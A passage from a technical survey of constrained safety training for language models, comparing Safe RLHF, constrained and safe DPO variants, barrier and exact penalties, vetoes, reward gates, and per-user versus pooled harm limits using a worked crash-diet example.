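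Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time) than when they gave a single preference (61.65%). The harm model learned from safety judgments on which they still disagreed about a third of the time, although all 70 had passed the same accuracy test.

For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the harm model's loss is

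−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × c(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for one with a safe label. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which teaches the model to rank. The other two act like comparisons with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and scores zero.

Those two label terms give the score a fixed zero, which a reward lacks, so that a limit such as d = 0 has a clear meaning. If the model scores the crash diet +1 and the moderate plan −1, the ranking term is 0.13 and the label terms add 0.63. Raising both scores by 3 would leave the ranking term at 0.13 but increase the label terms to 2.14, because the moderate plan, which is safe, would then score +2. Across the project's three rounds, the harm models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly and matched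 the safe/unsafe label for 85% to 96% of responses.

Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response, but they judged it too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead. They kept a running average of the harm scores and updated the logarithm of λ:

log λ_new = log λ + α × λ × (average harm − d)

The logarithm keeps λ positive. They also divided the training signal by 1 + λ and split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the harm score. These choices look like bookkeeping, but they change the target. The best policy for a given λ becomes proportional to

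π_ref(y | x) × exp(2(r − λc) / (β(1 + λ)))

At λ = 1 this is the usual solution. As λ grows, the exponent approaches −2c/β, so no λ can push the harm rate below a floor that depends on β. For Ben, with β = 1, the floor is 1.8%. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the floor negligible. But a developer who copies the design with a larger β could set a harm limit below the floor, which training can never meet.

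The project ran for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, the team sampled three to six responses per prompt, collected labels, trained new reward and harm models, and trained the policy further. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. The harm limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo score, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Many of the prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. The improvement combines the effects of the constraint, new data and two extra rounds of training.

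The comparison with fixed penalty weights is a better test of the constraint. Dai and colleagues trained seven models on r − νc, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the final λ gives the same policy, so Safe RLHF's advantage must have come from finding a value the seven weights missed or from the effect of changing λ during training. Either would be useful, since a developer doesn't know the right weight in advance, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

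Two other comparisons support separate labels and the combined loss. Training on single overall preferences improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. A plain safe/unsafe classifier also worked much less well as the harm score.

### Replacing reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a harm model and the policy. Its reinforcement learning stage takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) replace this stage with direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*.

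DPO can't train on people's original choices here because those choices don't reflect λ. Constrained DPO therefore relabels the data. It scores both responses in a pair with r − λc and draws a new winner with the Bradley-Terry probability for those scores. In Ben's pair, the crash diet wins 99.8% of the draws at λ = 0 and 5% at λ = 4.47. The developer runs DPO on the new choices, measures the resulting model's average harm, adjusts λ and repeats. The method still needs a reward model and a harm model to relabel the data.

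Liu, Zheng and Sun tested the method on Llama-2-7B with a harm limit of 0. They used learned reward and harm models to score five responses to each of 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Average reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

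Of the three models that met the harm limit, constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 came closest to it and kept the most reward. Safe RLHF's model went far below the limit and gave up reward to do so. The comparison is imperfect because that model started from Alpaca-7B instead of Llama 2. The harm scores at λ = 0.4 had a standard deviation of 16.70, so a large share of the responses must have scored above zero.

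*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) cuts the number of trained models from three to two. The method first runs DPO on helpfulness choices alone. The log-probability ratio between the resulting model and the reference model, multiplied by β, equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the first model can replace a reward model. The method then trains a second model directly on people's harm rankings, with a loss rearranged to include λ.

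They also prove that the method approaches the best constrained policy, which Safe RLHF did not. After K rounds of updates, the shortfall in the objective and the excess harm are each at most a term proportional to 1/√K plus errors from limited data. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds. The proof applies to a policy drawn at random from the K rounds, not to the last one.

In the experiments, Du and colleagues mostly fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, but in one version adjusted it with an existing harm model. The adjustment took less than an hour and clearly improved on λ = 2. Their models outscored every competitor on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but scored below the final Safe RLHF model on Safe RLHF's own test prompts. Their method also needed less memory than Safe RLHF. Almost all of their runs fit on a single 96 GB processor, while Safe RLHF's training did not.

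### Solving for the multiplier first

Retraining a language model for every new value of λ is wasteful, because the exact solution already predicts how the best policy will behave. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use it to find λ before any training. If the best policy for each λ goes back into the Lagrangian, what remains is a function of λ alone:

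D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log(average over π_ref's responses of exp((r − λ(c − d)) / β))

The right λ minimizes D. D is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and D depends only on responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them once and reused the scores for different harm limits. They then trained the model once, with DPO, on preferences relabeled by r − λc.

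They state the limit as a margin b, the amount by which the new model's average safety score, −c, must exceed the reference model's. A margin doesn't need a fixed zero, because a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels. They tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The safety improvement predicted using D for each λ closely matched the trained models' measured improvement, and the models nearly met their limits.

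The shortcut depends on the reference model's samples, which could matter for personal rewards. Suppose again that the reference model recommends the crash diet only 1% of the time, and that Ben's reward would raise this to 80% without a penalty. A set of 128 samples has a 28% chance of containing no crash diet, in which case the estimate for that prompt will include no harm to penalize. Averaging over many prompts helps, but the hardest case is still a strong preference for a response that the reference model rarely gives.

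### When the network can't reach the ideal policy

D also assumes that training can produce any probability distribution over responses. A real network can't, so the λ that is best in theory may not be best for the model. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this mismatch with a number ν, defined so that for any policy, the network can represent one within distance ν of it. The paper proves that the trained model's average harm differs from the ideal policy's by at most an amount proportional to √ν. The same kind of bound holds for the one-shot method, which previously had no such guarantee.

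Their own method starts from the one-shot λ, then alternates between fully training the model and updating λ. For each update, they measure the current model on 600 prompts with 64 responses each. At seven margins from 3 to 9, this method came closer to the requested safety improvement than the one-shot method, which tended to fall short at small margins and overshoot at large ones.

In a published run with a margin of 9, the safety improvement was 5.38 after the first iteration, then 11.30, 11.72 and 11.42, so the run ended well past the margin. The step size was 0.0005, so λ must have stayed within 0.01 of its starting value of 0.823. Most of the jump after the first iteration therefore probably came from extra training rather than from changes in λ.

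### Why the last model may not be the safe one

Solving fully for the policy at every λ is slow, so Safe RLHF updates the policy and λ together in small steps. Each update then changes the objective for the other. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple game to explain why this can fail. One player picks x to raise x × y and the other picks y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, each round of simultaneous updates multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + α²), so the players spiral away from it. The average of their positions can still approach the solution.

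The proof by Du and colleagues covers the average over training rounds, which is little use to a developer who deploys the final model. That model can be better or worse than one picked at random from the rounds. The KL penalty in real training dampens the oscillation but may not remove it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the policy chooses between two answers and may give the better-liked one at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is to change nothing. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6, ordinary updates keep oscillating around that policy without settling.

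Their remedy is an *optimistic* update, which uses the recent trend to anticipate the next step. In their language-model experiments, they replace the latest excess harm in the λ update with twice the latest value minus the previous one. If the excess has just fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, an ordinary update uses 0.6 and the optimistic one uses 0.2. λ therefore rises more slowly before the policy reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot. If training can reach any distribution, the latest policy and λ converge to the solution, and their distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. For a real network, the distance shrinks to a remainder that depends on the errors in each update.

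Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with both kinds of update. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive reward, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose large steps to make ordinary updates unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and the step for λ was at least twelve times theirs. The result shows that optimistic updates tolerate poor tuning better, which is useful when a developer trains many models, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates fail when carefully tuned.

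The main scores in this test, and in those by Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, came from the same harm model used in training. These scores indicate whether a method keeps the learned harm score within a limit, but they are weaker evidence of how many responses people would call harmful.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as one case of the broader problem of training a policy against the worst scoring rule in a set. They prove that alternating updates approach a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. The proof requires the objective to be curved in the variable that plays the role of λ. An ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so it would need an extra term for the result to apply.

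### Fixed data from different people

Latham and Moharrami study the setting closest to a personal reward with a shared harm model. Two groups of people compare the same responses. The developer maximizes the first group's reward and requires a minimum average reward for the second, the protected group. If the first group is one user and the second is everyone the responses might hurt, this is the same problem as training Ana's and Ben's assistants, but with a floor on welfare instead of a ceiling on harm. The developer can't collect more comparisons, so training has to account for errors in both rewards.

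Their analysis gives an upper bound on λ, which limits the range an algorithm has to search. For any policy that stays strictly within the limit, λ is at most the objective the policy gives up compared with unconstrained training, divided by the margin by which it beats the limit. For Ben, a policy that always recommends the moderate plan gives up about 6 points and beats the limit by 0.1, so λ is at most about 60. The true value is 4.47, so the bound is loose. It also grows with the user's preference, reaching about 200 when the reward gap is 20.

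The main algorithm starts at λ = 0 and takes steps of a fixed size. After T steps, the policy breaks the limit by at most the error in the second group's estimated reward plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. A cautious variant tightens the limit in advance by the size of that error, then finds λ by bisection, which halves the search range at each step. With high probability, the resulting policy meets the true limit. If the data are too poor to identify any policy that meets the tightened limit, the variant stops without returning a policy.

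Latham and Moharrami state that the limit applies to an average over a known set of prompts, not to each prompt or response. The algorithm must compute averages over the policy's responses exactly, which is feasible for a short list of candidate answers but not for free text. They also require rewards to be linear functions of fixed features.

The experiment with real data is a small check of the mechanics. It reverses the usual roles by maximizing safety subject to a floor on helpfulness, and the policy only chooses between two existing responses to each prompt. The shortfall from the floor dropped from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and was zero on the test data, measured with the same estimated rewards that the algorithm used. The step sizes followed a rule of thumb that the proof doesn't cover.

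The proofs by Du, Zhang, Li, Latham and their coauthors all assume bounded rewards. This is a mild assumption for a single reward that a developer has inspected, but personal rewards have no natural bound, so a developer who wants these guarantees has to impose one.

### Harm during training

These guarantees apply only to a model that has finished training. In Ben's example, the policy gets closer to the limit but is still over it at every update in the table. That does no damage in a laboratory, but an assistant that keeps learning from live conversations would be responding to real people while over the limit.

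*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method whose safety guarantees also cover training. It handles several harm limits at once and doesn't learn a reward model. It uses human comparisons to find which changes to the policy help, and yes-or-no safety judgments to estimate how close the policy is to each limit. Both signals are noisy, so the method has to make these estimates while trying to stay within the limits.

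## How strict a harm limit can be

Researchers use "hard limit" for several requirements. Constrained training adjusts λ until the average harm score meets a limit, which can still allow many harmful responses. Other limits apply to every prompt or every response, and a veto rules out harmful responses altogether.

### What each limit allows

Suppose a developer sets the harm limit d to 0, the border between safe and harmful. The crash diet has a harm score of +1 and the moderate plan −1, so a policy that recommends each half the time averages 0 and meets the limit. Constrained training therefore lowers the harm rate only to 50% for both users, with λ at 0.25 for Ana and 3 for Ben.

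Averaging over several prompts allows even more harmful advice. Suppose Ben asks for pasta recipes as often as for diet advice, and every recipe scores −3. If his assistant still recommends the crash diet in 99.8% of its answers about dieting, his average is about −1.0. That meets even the stricter limit of −0.9, so λ stays at zero and the diet advice he gets depends only on the personal reward.

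Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Further training with a limit on average harm didn't make the model any safer.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes limits on the average from *uniform* limits, which every response must meet, and *chance* limits, which cap the probability of crossing a threshold. The table compares these limits with three others. Its last column shows how often Ben's assistant may recommend the crash diet when the border is 0.

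| Limit | Requirement | Crash diet for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean harm score over all prompts and responses is at most d | Always, if his other answers are safe enough |
| High-confidence | Training returns a model over the average limit with probability at most δ | Always, for the same reason |
| Chance | At most a share ε of all responses are harmful | Always, if he rarely asks about dieting |
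| Per-prompt | The mean harm score for each prompt is at most d | Half the time |
| Per-response | No response that the policy can give scores above d | Never |
| Veto | Training excludes every response that the harm model flags, whatever its reward | Never |

A per-prompt limit prevents the pasta recipes from offsetting the harm from the diet, but each prompt then needs its own λ. Ben's λ would be 3 for the dieting prompt and 0 for the pasta prompt.

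A veto is one way to meet a per-response limit, but neither defines what to do when every available response is harmful. A *lexicographic* ranking covers this case by comparing responses on harm first and using the personal reward only to break ties. If all safe responses tie on harm, it selects the one with the highest personal reward, and if no response is safe, it selects the least harmful one.

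### More confidence in the average

A model that meets an average limit on its training data may still break it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make this unlikely by testing the trained model before release.

They divide the prompts into two sets. Training uses one set and a deliberately pessimistic limit, which requires the average harm score plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. The other set serves as a safety test. The developer scores the model's responses to m new prompts and computes

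upper bound = average harm + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and large m. If the upper bound exceeds the threshold, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to an earlier one. The probability of returning a model whose true average breaks the limit is then at most δ, here 10%.

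Whether a model passes the harm limit can depend on the number of test responses, because harm scores vary widely. The constrained DPO model that came closest to its limit had an average score of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound on its average would be −0.24, so it would pass at a threshold of 0. With 1,000, the bound would be +0.10 and it would fail. If its scores followed a bell curve, nearly half of its responses would be harmful in both cases. Testing more responses gives more confidence in the average, but the limit still doesn't cover individual responses.

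Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. Every model passed the test, and none broke the limit on a large separate data set. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of 30 clean runs, so this is fair evidence for the guarantee. In a second experiment with five thresholds from 0 to −12, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, but the researchers trained only one model per method and threshold.

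Chittepu and colleagues, however, trained their harm model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that give Safe RLHF's score a fixed zero. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mark the border between safe and harmful, and a guarantee about the average score gives little information about how many responses people would call harmful. The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts. It covers only one training run, so a developer who trains a separate model for each user could end up with a tenth of the models over the limit.

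### When a fixed penalty acts as an exact limit

Adjusting λ during training can be unstable, which makes a fixed λ attractive. An ordinary fixed penalty can't hold a policy to a chosen limit, because every increase in λ reduces harm further. A small change fixes this. The developer penalizes only the amount by which the average exceeds the limit:

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence) − λ × max(average harm − d, 0)

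Below the limit the penalty is zero, so it does not push the policy to become any safer. Suppose d = −0.9, which allows Ben the crash diet 5% of the time. With λ = 4 the penalty is too weak, and he gets the diet 12% of the time. With any λ of 4.47 or more, he gets it exactly 5% of the time. The value 4.47 is the Lagrange multiplier that constrained training finds for Ben. Optimization theorists call such a penalty *exact* because a finite λ reproduces the constrained solution.

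The required λ depends on the user's reward, and is about 11.5 for a user whose reward gap is 20. If a developer fixes λ at 10, Ben's assistant is held to recommending the diet 5% of the time, but this user's assistant recommends it 50% of the time. To limit every user's assistant with one fixed λ, the developer must know the largest possible reward gap. If personal rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ = 2 is enough for every user in this example.

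Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and the penalty weight λ is at least R_max / ε, then the best policy's average harm exceeds the limit by at most ε. They argue that a policy further over the limit would lose more than R_max to the penalty, which no reward could make up.

The proof also assumes that a policy within the limit earns a reward of at least zero. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so the safe choice is to use the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. For Ben this difference is 6, so keeping the excess to at most 0.1 requires λ = 60. For the user with a gap of 20, it requires λ = 200. These values are much larger than the exact ones because the theorem has to cover every problem with rewards in that range. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty that Pandit and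 colleagues add in training.

In practice they choose λ by trial and error instead of computing R_max. With λ = 30, all the responses in their test scored as safe, including those to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. In theory, raising λ further doesn't reduce helpfulness once the penalty is exact, but at 30 many safe responses near the border became noticeably less helpful.

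Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found its answer less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. They found it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the harm model and left separating the effects of the two changes to future work, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

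### Barriers

Dhillon and colleagues enforce average limits with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that rises as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. If z is the average harm minus the limit d, the barrier is −μ log(−z) while the policy is clearly within the limit, and a steep straight line near the limit and beyond it. The parameter μ sets the barrier's sharpness.

For a single limit, the barrier acts like a harm penalty with the multiplier

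λ = μ / max(−z, μ²)

Training starts with a large μ and gradually lowers it. At μ = 0.1, a policy with a slack of 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.2, while a policy over the limit has a multiplier of 10. At μ = 0.01, the multipliers are 0.02 and 100, so the barrier becomes almost flat inside the limit and very steep outside it. With d = −0.9, this method would give Ben the crash diet 3.9% of the time at μ = 0.1 and 4.9% at μ = 0.01, so the rate approaches the allowed 5% from below.

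When μ is above zero, the multiplier can't exceed 1/μ. If training stops at μ = 0.1, the multiplier is at most 10. For a user whose reward gap is 20, it would have to reach 11.5, so that user's assistant breaks the harm limit. A barrier therefore needs a bound on personal rewards for the same reason a fixed penalty does.

Dhillon and colleagues tested barriers while training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. When they limited response length, the average length fell within the chosen range for all ten ranges they tried. They also set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared barriers with an adjusted λ. Both methods met these minimums. The barrier models predicted the instruction data slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.804 to 0.820, compared with at least 0.822 for the adjusted λ. These differences are tiny next to the standard deviation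 of 0.3 between examples.

They kept to average limits because a limit on every response is hard to meet in practice, especially when a developer doesn't know which prompts users will send. Pandit and colleagues agree and argue that such a limit would make training brittle, because the limit depends on the single worst response.

### Counting only the harmful responses

Peng and colleagues aim to make every response safe. Their method, *rectified policy optimization* (RePO), replaces each harm score c with max(c, 0), so a harmful response keeps its positive score and a safe one scores zero. Since no score is negative, the average can be zero only if every score is zero. Requiring an average of zero therefore forbids every harmful response, and very safe responses cannot offset harmful ones.

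A harm limit is stricter when the max applies to each response than when it applies to the average. Pandit and colleagues apply it to the average, so a policy that recommends the crash diet half the time has no penalty at d = 0. Peng and colleagues apply it to each response, so the same policy has an average violation of 0.5. Applying the max to each response also removes the extra credit that ordinary harm penalties give to flat refusals.

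RePO repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the harm model divides the answers into safe and harmful ones.
2. For safe answers, training aims only at a higher reward.
3. For harmful answers, it aims at a higher value of (r − λc) / (1 + λ).
4. λ rises by a step size times the average of max(c, 0), up to a ceiling λ_max.

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this λ never falls. No policy can make the average violation negative, so Slater's condition fails and there may be no finite multiplier that solves the problem. If training found the exact best policy after every update to λ, with a step size of 1 and no ceiling, Ben's harm rate would fall to about 1% after a hundred updates and 0.1% after a thousand, but never reach zero.

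Peng and colleagues trained two models with RePO and compared them with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which runs direct preference optimization in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. They scored one set of answers with the harm model used in RePO's training and had GPT-4 judge answers to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Average harm | Safe by harm model | Safe by GPT-4 |
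|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The table contains clear cases of compensation. Safe RLHF's version of Llama 3.2 3B had an average harm score of −6.92, well below a limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses were harmful by the same harm model. RePO had the highest share of safe responses in all four comparisons, and its average reward was also higher than before training. For Alpaca-7B, other teams had released the two competing models, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. Even with RePO, 4% to 9% of responses were harmful by its own harm model, so it did not meet the per-response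 limit it aims for.

### Why a finite penalty never reaches zero

Even with perfect training, any finite λ leaves some probability of a harmful response. With rectified scores, the log-odds of the crash diet under Ben's best policy are 6 − λ, since the diet's penalty is λ and the moderate plan's is zero. At λ = 20, he gets the diet about once in 1.2 million answers.

Because of the KL penalty, the best policy always assigns some probability to every response that the reference model might give, however large λ is. Giving a response a tiny probability p instead of none lowers the KL divergence by roughly p × log(1/p) and raises the harm penalty by only λ × p. As p shrinks, log(1/p) grows without limit and eventually exceeds any λ. Without the KL penalty, any λ above 6 would stop Ben's assistant from recommending the diet at all.

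This is why a fixed penalty can enforce an average limit exactly but cannot enforce a ban exactly. At a harm rate of 5%, the pull of the KL penalty is finite and a large enough λ can match it. At 0% the pull is infinite, so no finite λ can match it. RePO puts a ceiling on λ, so the final stage of its training applies a finite penalty of this kind. Dividing by 1 + λ in step 3 also limits the penalty, as it does in Safe RLHF.

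To reach zero, a developer has to make the penalty infinite, which is a veto. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, write the veto into the reward:

r_veto(x, y) = r(x, y) if c(x, y) ≤ 0, and −∞ otherwise

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the best policy gives every flagged response a probability of exactly zero. The relative odds of safe responses don't change. Ben would never get the crash diet, but his harmless preferences, such as metric units, would still have their full effect. The veto works without a bound on r because no finite reward can offset −∞.

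A developer can't compute with an infinite reward, so Kim and colleagues apply the veto through the training data, swapping and discarding pairs as Nguyen and colleagues do. They then run ordinary direct preference optimization, with no separate reward or harm model, and prove that it has the same target as training on r_veto. They can also add a margin that widens the gap between safe and harmful responses faster without changing the target.

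The trained model only approaches this target, because training ends after a finite number of steps and the last layer of a language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero. Reducing the probability of a harmful response to exactly zero therefore requires a filter that blocks harmful responses during or after generation.

In a summary of their experiments, Kim and colleagues put safety at close to 100% and name conservativeness as the price.

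### Gates and switches

Other developers have combined the two scores with rules that resemble a veto but use ordinary numbers. Meta trained *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open language models, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both scoring between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score as the reward for prompts that Meta had tagged as safety-related and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

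This switch keeps a clearly unsafe answer from earning a high reward, however helpful it is. But it can still rank a harmful answer above a safe one. On an untagged prompt, a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns 0.05.

OpenAI used multiplication instead when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward as

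reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Minor violations get scores in between. A borderline answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.45, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4. The gate therefore closes only for severe harm, and lesser harm still trades against helpfulness.

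Severe violations also keep some probability under a KL penalty, because their reward of zero is finite. Suppose the reference model gives a safe answer and a harmful one equal probability, and β = 0.1. If the safe answer has a reward of 1, the harmful one appears about 0.005% of the time. If the best safe answer earns only 0.1, the harmful one appears 27% of the time. The gate therefore works best when a good safe answer is available. Yuan and colleagues encourage such answers by giving high helpfulness scores to refusals that include an explanation and useful alternatives.

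Yuan and colleagues tested this approach with two models that differed only in their safety training. The first learned when to refuse a request, and the second learned from the product reward and from examples of partial, safe answers. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policies rated 90% of the second model's responses safe, against 87% for the first. The reviewers found the second model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The second model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. These results favor the gate over refusal training, but the researchers didn't compare the gate with a subtracted penalty or a constraint.

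Their helpfulness score is the same for all users. If a developer replaced it with a raw personal reward, the gate could favor a harmful answer. Suppose Ben's reward is 3 for the crash diet and −3 for the moderate plan. With safety scores of 0 and 1, the products are 0 and −3, so the gate ranks the crash diet higher, and with β = 1 he gets it 95% of the time. To avoid this, the developer has to map the personal reward to a nonnegative range first.

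### What a veto costs

A veto works only if every prompt has at least one permitted response. Kim and colleagues assume that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some δ > 0 on each prompt. If every response to a prompt is harmful, all the weights in the formula are zero and no best policy exists.

A refusal usually meets this requirement, provided that the harm model recognizes it as safe. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which Safe RLHF's harm model flagged a refusal as unsafe. A user wanted to get sensitive information from government databases, and the assistant answered that social engineering is dangerous and unethical and told the user not to try it. A veto based on such a model can block both the harmful answer and the refusal.

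False alarms also block useful answers. Pandit and colleagues had experts check 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, and at least 714 were safe. Safe RLHF's harm model accepted only 86 of the safe ones, so a veto would have blocked at least 628 safe responses. The harm model that Pandit and colleagues trained on plain safe/unsafe labels accepted 714. The prompts came from the paper's own test set, which includes many with alarming words, so ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

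They offer two explanations. The first is that training on comparisons can make a safe response score as harmful merely because judges found another safe response even safer. In their example, the safer response scores −0.9 and the data contain two comparisons for every safety label, so the other safe response gets a fitted score of +0.1, which counts as harmful. But the example doesn't match Safe RLHF's actual loss, which adds a label term for each response in every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the fitted score is −0.45, which is safe. The second explanation, that the harm model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning, fits the flagged refusal better.

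A veto also turns small errors in the harm score into large effects near the border. For the patient on a supervised fast, the reward is 2 higher for a frank answer than for a vague one. If the harm model scores the frank answer +0.1 and the vague one −0.4, the veto blocks the frank answer. If the harm model had scored both 0.2 lower, the patient would get the frank answer 88% of the time.

A developer can soften a hard harm limit by vetoing only answers with harm scores well above zero and applying a finite penalty to borderline ones. This blocks fewer good answers, but it also lets more harmful ones past the veto, and a strong enough user preference can outweigh the penalty on those.

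## One multiplier and limit for all users, or one for each

The harm limits so far have applied to one user's assistant at a time. A developer with many users also has to decide whether to limit the average harm across all users' responses or apply the same limit to each user's average.

### Two versions of the same limit

Write H_u for the average harm score of the responses that user u receives, and J_u for that user's objective, which is the average personal reward minus the KL penalty. The pooled problem is

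maximize the average of J_u over users, subject to (average of H_u over users) ≤ d

It has one limit and therefore one multiplier, so every user's assistant trains on r_u − λc with the same λ. The per-user problem is

maximize J_u for each user u, subject to H_u ≤ d

The per-user problem has a separate limit and multiplier λ_u for each user. Kang describes personalized alignment with one policy per user and a single reference model for all of them. In that setting, each user's limit involves only that user's policy, so the problem splits into independent ones of the kind that constrained training already solves.

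The table shows how each version affects Ana and Ben when the limit on the harm rate is 5%, or d = −0.9. The last two rows are variants. One gives both users Ben's multiplier, and the other adds a cap of 8% per user to the pooled limit.

| Rule | λ for Ana | λ for Ben | Ana's harm rate | Ben's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each user | 1.72 | 4.47 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% on average | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.05% | 10% |
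| Ben's λ for both | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 5% on average and at most 8% each | 2.20 | 4.22 | 2% | 8% |

The pooled limit holds exactly, but Ben still gets the crash diet at twice the 5% rate. Ana barely uses her share of the allowance, so the rest goes to Ben, who gains more reward from it. Emissions permits similarly end up with the firms that value them most. Pooling raises Ben's objective by 0.42 and lowers Ana's by 0.22, so their sum rises by about 0.20.

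Whether a pooled limit is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. If the harmful responses help users defraud strangers, total harm matters most, and a pooled limit allows the most reward for a given total. But the crash diet hurts Ben himself, and Ana's caution doesn't protect him.

The problem gets worse when users like Ben are rare. Suppose one user in a hundred has Ben's reward and the other 99 have Ana's. A pooled limit of 5% then gives λ = 1.82, and Ben gets the crash diet 91% of the time while everyone else gets it 4.1% of the time. The result also depends on whether the developer averages over users or over responses. If the developer averages over responses, and Ana sends nine messages about dieting for every one Ben sends, Ben gets the diet 47% of the time.

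*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a bound on how much an AI agent's performance may change from one version to the next, and the same arithmetic applies to any quantity that can't be negative, such as a harm rate. If the average over everyone is at most δ, the average over a group that makes up a share w of the total is at most δ / w. Ben is half of the two-user population, so his bound is 5% / 0.5 = 10%, and he nearly reaches it. If he were one user in a hundred, his bound would be 500%, which is no protection. The bound doesn't hold for raw harm scores because they can fall below zero, so one user's very safe answers can offset any amount of harm to another.

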